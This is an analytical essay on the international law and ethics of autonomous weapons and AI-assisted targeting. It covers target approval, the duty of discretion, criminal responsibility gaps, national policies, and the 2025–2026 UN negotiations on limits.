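The two attacks on the left are much easier to defend than the two on the right. What commanders know therefore matters more for avoiding unlawful strikes than how specific the target information is.

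Specificity is still valuable because it gives people something to investigate. Staff can watch the man's house, count the people who live there and look for evidence that he is a baker. They can't do this for a warship that nobody has found yet. Specificity also makes the first commander's ignorance harder to excuse, since the law requires feasible checks and more checks are feasible for a named man at a known address.

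### What approvers need

Approvers need the evidence behind a recommendation and the date of that evidence. The words "Revolutionary Guard facility" gave an officer no reason to stop, but the 2018 image of the Minab school would have.

The people who approve targets also need time. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 50 hours each for a team of ten. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such technology, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Armed forces could use the time they save to check each target more thoroughly, or to attack more targets.

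Approvers must also be able to refuse. If a commander judges staff by how many targets they process, an officer who keeps sending targets back will look slow. Refusing would be easier if a target dropped off the list unless someone approved it, and if officers did not have to justify asking for more evidence.

Approvers need to know how often the system is wrong about the type of target proposed under current conditions. Armed forces could test approvers by adding known false targets to training lists and counting how many they reject. The results would be better evidence of human control than signed approval for every strike.

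Supporters of these systems can plausibly reply that software may verify targets better than rushed people do. A program could compare every target with recent satellite images and analysts' old notes, and might have found the 2019 remarks about Minab. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. People can also make things worse by ignoring a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected this and shot the plane down.

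Software that can only remove targets from a list is safer than software that adds them, because a false alarm spares a target. But staff may start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is lawful, which is close to what some people at Centcom reportedly expected of Maven.

Better verification would also not limit the number of attacks. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on such software, for example by allowing them only against high-value targets. Checking targets one at a time can't replace such a limit,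 because all 50 targets found in a day might pass.

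## Whether someone must choose each particular target

Many critics of autonomous weapons think a machine should never choose which target to attack. They therefore object to sending a drone to hunt for radars over empty desert without a person approving each one, even though the drone may harm no civilians. Human approval of a particular target does not always prevent mistakes, since the target people approved at Minab turned out to be a school.

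They claim that force against a person or object is permissible only if a human being decided on that particular person or object. A decision about a class isn't enough, however narrow the class or good the results. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, wrote that a human being "should decide afresh" each time. Kevin Jon Heller quotes this in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, along with a similar argument the ICRC made in 2018. Under the ICRC's argument, the user's intent has to apply to each attack, as it does when an operator picks one armoured vehicle at one street corner.

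The claim would rule out a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile. But an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds would satisfy it, because the officer has decided on a particular person. Supporters of the claim therefore need "decided" to mean that someone really considered the case.

### The duty to exercise discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, derive such a duty from the law that governs public officials. Lieblich set out the steps in a talk to a UN meeting on these weapons, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016):

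1. Most modern wars set a strong army against an armed group, often in a failing state. The army has power over the civilians there much as a government does, so it owes them some of a government's duties.
2. Officials must consider each case and may not tie their own hands in advance.
3. The treaty duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians places the same obligation on armies, up to the last moment before an attack.
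4. An autonomous weapon applies rules that people fixed earlier and can't reflect on whether they suit the case. Anyone who releases one has tied the army's hands.

The duty has two purposes. It shows respect for the people affected, and it leads to better decisions, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a war.

Defenders answer that the commander exercises discretion when launching the weapon. Lieblich replies that commanders haven't exercised discretion over a weapon if they can't predict what it will do, and that a weapon they can predict exactly is too simple to comply with the law of armed conflict. The second claim is doubtful, because a simple weapon can comply in simple surroundings, such as an area of sea where only enemy warships carry the radar that triggers it.

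The comparison with officials also gives little support for requiring someone to choose every target by hand. *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, one of the cases Lieblich cites, allowed a British ministry to apply a general rule about grants, provided it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, an army could decide about a whole class of targets if someone could still make exceptions. That supports supervising the weapon during its flight.

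Lieblich extends the duty to enemy soldiers, though more cautiously. The law has traditionally let armies attack soldiers because of their status, whatever they are doing. Lieblich argues that the moral reason for this is the threat soldiers pose, so somebody must remain alert to those who no longer pose one. Again, this requires a person who can stop an attack on a soldier who surrenders, but that person need not have selected the soldier as a target.

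### Dignity and the power to hold back

Heyns also argued that letting a machine decide whether to use force against someone treats that person as an object. His objection resembles the complaint that target profiles reduce people to measurements, but his is about who makes the decision. On this view, a human must recognise the victim as a person before the killing, and nobody does this if a weapon finds the victim by itself.

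Heller replies that most modern killing fails this test. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet don't see the people they attack as individuals, and neither do gunners who fire back at a battery their radar has located. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a machine aimed the missile. Heller concedes that no argument can refute someone who thinks being killed by a machine is worse than being mistakenly killed by a person, but doubts that many people think so.

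He is right that a bomber crew shows its victims little recognition. The appeal to dignity also gives no reason to choose each object individually unless there are people inside it, so it doesn't apply to an unmanned radar.

A related argument survives these objections better. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if machines come to obey the law better than soldiers do. The law permits attacks but does not require them, so people can show more restraint than it demands. Heller discusses a German soldier at Anzio in the Second World War whom the other side could lawfully have shot but spared. Heller objects that the man might have gone on to kill prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to use mercy sparingly, whereas a drone that can no longer be recalled rules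 it out. Losing that option matters much more when the target is a man on foot than when it is a missile a few seconds from a ship.

### Attacks in which nobody picks the victim

Heller's more general reply is that a human being always decides to kill. A weapon carries out a rule that people gave it, such as to fire if a camera image matches the database with a probability above 95%, and in his view the people who chose the rule made the decision. But deciding that any tank in a valley may be destroyed is different from deciding to destroy a particular tank, and Heller accepts that nobody can know every target beforehand. His reply shows that people decide to attack, but not that they choose each particular target, as critics demand.

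He therefore also argues that armies have never needed to choose each particular target. The table includes three of his examples, plus a missile fired at a ship and the drone itself.

| Attack | Place | Time | What people have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery fire on a position | The position | Seconds or minutes after firing | An area, but none of the soldiers in it |
| Missile fired at a warship | Wherever the ship is | Minutes after launch | The ship, but none of its crew |
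| Mark 46 torpedo dropped after a sonar contact | Within the torpedo's range | Minutes after release | Any submarine there |
| CAPTOR mine, used in the Cold War | Around the mine | Whenever a submarine comes | Any submarine that sounds Soviet |
| Radar-hunting drone | Somewhere in the search area | Within hours of launch | Any radar that matches |

The artillery and the missile show that attackers need not choose each person they kill. Wood points out that the law even lets them attack knowing that civilians will die, provided they respect the limits of proportionality and precaution. Nobody chooses the particular object that the torpedo or the mine hits, either. Anyone who holds that someone must choose each particular target has to condemn both weapons.

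Some critics would accept part of that. Lieblich says the comparison with landmines exposes what is wrong with landmines rather than excusing autonomous weapons. Heller describes his examples as long accepted, but they include "signature strikes", in which drone crews attack unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern, and these strikes have been controversial for years.

Lieblich distinguishes artillery from autonomous weapons because a shell lands so soon after firing that circumstances rarely change, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for a target for hours. But a long wait matters less where few civilian objects could trigger the weapon, as in the deep water where CAPTOR mines lay.

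In the acceptable cases, the people who decide have good grounds to believe that whatever the weapon strikes will be a lawful target. Knowing the place, the time or the particular target matters because each can provide those grounds. But knowing the place isn't decisive, since gunners can know the exact coordinates of a crowded market, and neither is knowing the particular target, as the torpedo shows. The law on bombardment fits this account because it forbids attackers to treat several separate military objectives in a town as one. Barrage fire is therefore a fair precedent for releasing a weapon over a trench line, but a poor one for releasing it over a town.

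Heller adds that a rule against these weapons would forbid them even if they saved civilians. Some philosophers who are uneasy about autonomous weapons agree that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their objections. Heller expects such weapons to comply with the law better than soldiers eventually, but some of his evidence is remote from war, such as software that sorts photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) objects that armies publish too little about human mistakes for anyone to compare soldiers with autonomous weapons. She adds that people and machines now share most of the work, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong strike was a human error or a machine error.

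### What a court would have to prove

Someone may still have to be accountable for each death even if nobody has to choose each target. Critics fear a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held accountable for a harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that using highly autonomous weapons in war is unethical unless someone can be held responsible for what the weapons do.

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. When the accused chose only a class of targets and an area, the possible states of mind are:

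- *Intent.* The accused means to bring about the harm. A commander who sends a weapon to kill anyone it finds in a refugee camp intends every death there, without knowing a single name.
- *Knowledge.* The accused doesn't want the harm but is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", for example because civilian lorries always use the road and always match the profile.
- *Recklessness.* The accused knows there is a serious risk that the weapon will hit civilians and launches it anyway.
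- *Negligence.* The accused didn't notice the risk but should have.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) traces how the court's judges have interpreted this requirement. In 2007 they held in *Lubanga* that foreseeing a risk and accepting it was enough. Two years later, in *Bemba*, they rejected that view and required the harm to be virtually certain, which is now the court's leading interpretation. Some scholars still think conscious risk-taking should count. Heller notes that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law.

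The refugee camp example shows that courts can convict people who never chose a particular victim. Cases in which the accused wanted to hit only lawful targets are harder. Under the strict standard, the less predictable a weapon is, the more easily its user can argue that the harm wasn't virtually certain. A recklessness standard would reduce this advantage, because using a weapon known to be unpredictable is itself a risk, but it might still not cover everyone. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, warns that working with machines changes what people perceive, so they may not be aware of the risk in the way the law requires.

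### The aid convoy

Suppose a commander orders an operator to send a weapon along 40 kilometres of road for six hours to destroy the enemy's military lorries. It mistakes an aid convoy for military traffic, destroys the lorries and kills the drivers. The outcome in law depends mainly on what the commander knew at launch:

| The commander's knowledge | Commander's liability for the attack | State's responsibility |
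|---|---|---|
| Staff had checked with the aid agencies, and the convoy made an unannounced detour | None | Probably none |
| A notice about the convoy lay unread at headquarters | None, because negligence is not enough | Yes, for not taking feasible precautions |
| The convoy might use the road, and the software might mistake it | Probably none at the ICC, but possible in courts that accept recklessness | Yes, unless the precautions and the risk were reasonable |
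| The convoy would use the road, and its lorries would almost certainly match | Possible, but disputed | Yes |
| The commander had aid lorries added to the profile in order to stop the aid | Yes, because of direct intent | Yes |

Suppose a commander knows that 20 aid lorries will pass and that the software wrongly matches 2% of civilian lorries. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 33%. Many people would call accepting that risk reckless, but it is far from virtual certainty. Raising the chance to 99% would take about 228 lorries. But if the commander knows that the aid agency uses the same model of lorry as the enemy, a wrong match may be virtually certain with a single lorry.

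A court might not convict the commander of attacking civilians, even if the commander was nearly certain that the attack would hit them. According to Bo, crimes of this kind have required direct intent, and the defence would say that the commander directed the attack at military lorries. Prosecutors could instead allege a disproportionate attack, but they would have to prove that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

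The operator's liability depends on the operator's own knowledge. An operator who launches the weapon on orders, with no reason to expect the convoy, has committed no crime. But if the operator learned in training that the software always matches aid lorries, saw the notice about the convoy and launched anyway, the operator may be guilty even though the commander knew nothing.

That would also expose the commander to *command responsibility*, the rule that makes military commanders liable for crimes by people under their control. It applies if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Negligence can therefore be enough, unlike in the table. Prosecutors don't have to name the guilty subordinate if they can identify that person's unit.

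Nearly all scholars agree, however, that a weapon is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A commander who carelessly fails to notice that an operator is about to destroy an aid convoy may therefore be guilty. If a drone is about to destroy the convoy instead, the same carelessness doesn't make the commander guilty unless some person involved has committed a crime, even if the same number of people die.

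Suppose the operator sees the aid agency's markings on video and could call off the attack, but does nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* raises this problem with a weapon that is meant for tanks but targets a bus. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains why the operator's criminal liability varies between legal systems. Liability for failing to act usually applies to crimes defined by their result. The Rome Statute punishes the act of directing an attack at civilians, whereas the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, which a failure to act can cause. Bo expects failures to supervise to become more important as machines do more of the targeting. This rule would not cover an operator whose weapon had no communication link, since nobody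 can be guilty of failing to stop what they could not stop. Courts would then have to examine the decision to launch the weapon without a link.

Heller thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find someone responsible. In his example, a weapon kills policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for soldiers'. The programmer knew about this flaw, but the officer did not. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. But helpers are normally guilty only if someone else committed the crime, and the officer did not commit one. Prosecutors would have to show that the programmer committed the crime through the unwitting officer, which is much harder if the programmer merely knew of the flaw.

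If each mission carries a 5% risk of hitting an aid convoy, and the risks are independent, 60 missions carry a 95% chance of hitting at least one. The general who approves the whole campaign can therefore be almost certain that a convoy will be hit, though no commander of a single mission can be almost certain that theirs will hit one. Criminal courts usually examine one attack at a time, so they may never consider what the general knew. Heller is right that after a first mistake nobody could easily claim to be unaware of the danger, but the ICC's standard requires more than knowing of a danger.

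A state's responsibility is simpler to establish, because the acts of its armed forces count as its own and nobody has to prove that an individual had a guilty mind. The state is still usually responsible only if it broke the law. Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warns that accountability has traditionally rested on control and foreseeability, and that greater autonomy reduces both. If the staff took every feasible precaution and the convoy made its unannounced detour, the victims' families may have no claim. To address this, states could agree to compensate victims of wrongful strikes regardless of fault.

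Heller's main reply is that the gap in criminal responsibility exists even when no machines are involved. A pilot who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly careless. Bo agrees that such gaps exist but says nobody has to accept them. She also fears that courts will blame whoever was closest to the machine. After some aircraft accidents, investigators held pilots responsible for failures of automated systems that the pilots barely controlled. There have been no prosecutions over autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting, so nobody knows how courts will rule.

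Heller has the stronger argument about particular targets. The pilot escapes conviction despite having chosen a particular vehicle, while the commander at the refugee camp is convicted without having chosen anyone in particular. Requiring a person to pick each target would therefore close few of these gaps. Accepting recklessness as a basis for guilt, or making states pay, would help the drivers' families more.

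### Writing the decision down in advance

Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a way to make people responsible for attacks that happen too fast, too slowly or in too many places for them to follow. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", the people in command would decide beforehand, while they have time to think and can consult experts, what an autonomous system may do.

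Before signing, they would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulation could slow down a cyber weapon that reacts in milliseconds, so people could examine each step, or speed up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt reasons that people are morally responsible only if they act freely, are able to make the decision, and can reasonably foresee its consequences. The preparation is meant to help them foresee those consequences.

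The medical comparison has weaknesses. Commanders decide about other people, who have not consented, rather than about their own bodies as patients do. A doctor also reads the directive when treating the patient and can see if the patient's situation differs from the one it describes. A weapon can recognize only the exceptions people have given it, so Lieblich could fairly call the directive a written promise not to exercise discretion later.

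Such a document could still be valuable as evidence. In the convoy case, a court would want to know whether the commander had heard about the convoy, what error rate the testers had reported, and who had last checked the road. A directive that recorded these facts with times and names would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else. The court could also use it with the weapon's logs to tell a bad decision from a malfunction.

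Devitt leaves the legal requirements and operational limits for each directive to others, but these details matter. A directive that says only "military lorries, northern road, six hours" would protect the commander more than the convoy, because it would show that someone approved the mission but not what they knew. The directive should also state which new facts cancel the approval and who must act on them. If the commander signs at six and the notice about the convoy arrives at seven, someone has to read the notice, know that it cancels the mission and be able to call the weapon back.

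## The limits that states have set or proposed

No treaty requires a commander to write down such conditions before launching an autonomous weapon, or states how precisely its targets must be specified. States have not agreed on a dedicated protocol, so the general law of armed conflict applies (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). On what Bruun and colleagues call a common reading, that law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. It is still disputed whether a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets.

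States have set much more exact limits on other weapons. The 1996 protocol on mines, part of the same UN convention, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. No treaty has comparable figures for autonomous weapons. Some states have written their own policies instead, and the Group of Governmental Experts has spent years working on a text that has no such figures.

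### The American review

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that judgement does not require manual control. An officer who releases a radar-hunting drone can therefore satisfy the directive without seeing the radar it attacks.

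The directive, which Scharre has annotated, also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them what the system is doing. These rules help keep a weapon within its mission, but they don't limit how large or long that mission can be.

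Senior officials judge whether a weapon meets these requirements, once before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent, but can't waive the legal review.

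Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds from the senior review:

- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels under an operator's supervision
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that attack objects. A gun that shoots down rockets is exempt from the review, but a sentry gun that fires by itself at intruders is not. The directive allows the sentry gun if senior officials approve it.

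A weapon that hunts for radars needs the review because it searches for targets and is not defensive. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explains that the main concern behind the American definitions is that people can rely on such weapons to select targets.

That is a sensible reason for extra scrutiny, but the officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before a commander decides where to send it and for how long. They can check that the software recognises radars, but not whether a particular valley is empty on a particular day. In 2026 Sari was still citing the January 2023 version of the directive.

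### Other national policies

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people can provide this by supervising the weapon or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A weapon that searches for and attacks radars could therefore qualify if its area and time limits are well chosen, even if nobody supervises it.

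Dutch policy is more explicit about what must be known before deployment. The government adopted its advisers' definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human decides to deploy it, attacks targets matching criteria people have set. Whoever makes that decision should have adequate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. But if the weapon is going to search for its target, that person can have information only about the type of target.

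Ukraine reportedly bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, a rule that seems stricter than either policy. Ukraine has more to gain from such weapons than most countries, so its ban is some evidence that armed forces can accept a strict limit in wartime. But officials were already discussing whether to relax the ban, so it may not last.

### How the limits changed in the UN group

The Group of Governmental Experts called for limits on targets, time and area in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) included limits on time and space among the areas where states' positions were converging. An early 2025 draft, which Article 36 quotes, covered the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation".

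The December 2025 version went further. Under the GGE on LAWS text, states should:

- have a human assess legal obligations, particularly in relation to the weapon's effects
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that they can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
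- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

The last item would have mattered most for target selection, but its wording was loose. It referred to "military objects", whereas the term defined in law is "military objectives". The ICRC took "military objects" to mean objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, but a government might have argued that the term also covered a hotel full of troops.

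By July 2026 the chair's draft no longer contained this restriction. It still contained the other limits when Human Rights Watch addressed the Group on 1 September. In its statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the organization lists scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, and urges states to keep all of these limits.

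During that final week the chair suggested new wording that left out the number of engagements. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC asked for this term to be restored and denied that it merely repeated "scale". The ICRC is right that the two differ, since a drone with one warhead and a drone with ten can search the same area for the same time. A fixed maximum would work badly for a ship's gun, because the gun might reach it while missiles were still approaching. But the draft required only that users be able to limit the weapon, and the ICRC pointed out that they need not always do so.

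Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC also regarded all the measures as required, and noted that the draft already let users adapt them because it set no maximum area or time. Canada wanted more flexibility, and argued that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

States also disagreed over the draft's phrase "human judgement and control", which the chair changed to "control and human judgment". Israel had objected that the original phrase suggested continuous human control of the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that direct human control is only one of several kinds of control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The new wording makes it easier to count a boundary programmed before launch as control, even if nobody can contact the weapon afterwards.

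Ireland suggested that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do so in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. This objection is good for a ship's gun but weak for a drone that searches for six hours. A rule could require continuing supervision only where there is time for it.

### What survived in September

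On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but still supported the text. According to another UN transcript, Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned against weakening it further.

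States weakened it anyway before adopting it in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version lost its references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The fate of the main limits is as follows:

| Limit | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
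|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target, duration and area | Yes | Yes | Probably kept; not among the cuts Human Rights Watch lists |
| Number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Probably gone; the chair dropped it in the final week |
| Restriction to military objects | Yes | No | Apparently not restored |
| Assessment by a human | Yes | Yes | Kept at least as a general requirement of human judgement |
| Only people may change the mission | Yes | Yes | Probably kept; Türkiye referred to it on the last evening |
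| Predictability and reliability | No | Yes | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | Cut |

Predictability is the most serious loss for weapons that search, because a commander who knows nothing about the individual target depends on knowing how the weapon will behave. The loss is partial, because the chair later told states that the measures for reducing risk still depend on people being able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects. But understanding a weapon does not show that it works, since a commander might understand that its software is unreliable among trees.

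Türkiye also stated its reading of the text for the record before the adoption. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that a weapon may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Türkiye opposes using the Group's work as a step towards a treaty, so it had reason to choose a modest reading, but even that reading requires a person to set the mission.

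### Two more years

The Group's report is not binding. It went to the convention's five-yearly Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

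Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". States compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The Group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports. States could therefore end up with a protocol, a political declaration or no agreement.

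### May a weapon attack a target that nobody has chosen?

The September text implicitly permits some weapons that pick targets from a class, because it regulates such weapons without banning all of them. Most governments and organisations in the debate accept this, but they disagree about which limits should apply and who should set them.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, and both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The best American argument, from a 2019 US working paper, is that a weapon able to single out enemy forces may harm fewer civilians than mines or artillery. A rigid limit could push commanders towards these cruder weapons. This is a good argument against banning such autonomous weapons, but not against requiring them to be predictable, since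 no one can know that a weapon is more discriminating unless it is predictable.

Russia gave similar reasons at a preparatory meeting for the conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, Russia said that these weapons can reduce harm and that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. One argument for this is that a method that works on a warship may be useless in a trench. Austria replies that many national interpretations would undermine the law. If each government defines control for itself, other governments can't easily show that it has failed to exercise control.

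China is somewhere between these two and the supporters of a treaty. It supports developing rules within the convention, as long as states agree by consensus. In a 2022 working paper to the Group, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Acceptable ones would stay under human control, and people could suspend them at any time.

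China's approach is attractive because it singles out the most dangerous weapons and leaves useful ones alone. But if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, hardly any real weapon will qualify. A radar-hunting weapon with a fixed signal library would not count as unacceptable, because it does not learn. Yet it would not count as acceptable either once the enemy had jammed its link, because nobody could then suspend it.

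The ICRC would allow a weapon to attack an object that nobody has chosen, if the object is military by nature and users can anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects. It told the Group that the law requires people to control these effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Its best reason is the practical one that a narrow type of target, a small area and a short mission leave fewer chances for a mistake. It would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people.

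The ICRC (2026) cites the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that such rules can work. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are weaker precedents, because the United States, Russia and China never joined them, and their armed forces are among those that matter most for autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots wants much the same division. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. So even the main campaign against these weapons does not demand that a person choose each radar to be attacked. Its strongest argument is for acting early, because armed forces will be much harder to persuade to give up a weapon once they have built their tactics around it. In November it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in a statement, Human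 Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which urged states to act before these systems become entrenched in military practice.

The states that want a treaty disagree about how specific target information must be. Bangladesh would require the most human control. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets", its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, and should extend to the specific targets. Bangladesh argued that this would make attacks more predictable and reduce unintended ones. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out a radar-hunting weapon even over an empty desert. Ireland and Brazil focused on how a choice of target becomes less reliable with time and distance, which would still allow short searches. All of these states could support a treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions, but they would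 still have to decide which of these applies to radar-hunting weapons.

### Radars in a desert, lorries near a town

One commander might send a drone to spend an hour searching an empty desert for one type of enemy radar, while another might send a drone to spend six hours searching the roads around a town for army lorries. Both drones fall within the Group's characterisation, because people have chosen only a class of targets.

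The radar hunt would probably satisfy every version of the text. The target is military by nature, the area and time are limited, and a person can judge beforehand what the drone is likely to hit. If the desert is as empty as the commander thinks, the lack of a limit on the number of engagements makes little difference. Only a rule requiring people to choose each target, as Bangladesh proposed, would forbid the mission.

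The deleted limits would have restricted the lorry hunt. On the ICRC's reading, the December text would have confined the drone to vehicles that are military by nature. That might include an army lorry built for military use, but it would exclude a baker's van that soldiers had borrowed. A commander would also have had to limit the number of attacks, so that a drone that mistook delivery lorries for army lorries could not keep hitting them.

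Under the September text, the commander still has to judge whether the attack complies with the law. If the surviving limits are as general as those in the earlier drafts, the commander must also consider the types of target, the area and the time. But a limit could be six hours on 40 kilometres of road or ten minutes on one kilometre, and the text does not specify which is strict enough. Nor does it specify how many civilian lorries are too many, or how often the software may be wrong.

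In an area like the earlier one with 998 civilian lorries, where only about 8% of the attacks hit their intended targets, the mission would already be unlawful under existing rules. With a few civilian lorries on the road, the ICRC would still object if users could expect them to trigger a strike, while the American approach might allow the attack after feasible precautions. The September text does not settle which approach applies. Because it is not binding, the commander of the lorry hunt could be held to account only under rules that applied before the Group wrote it.
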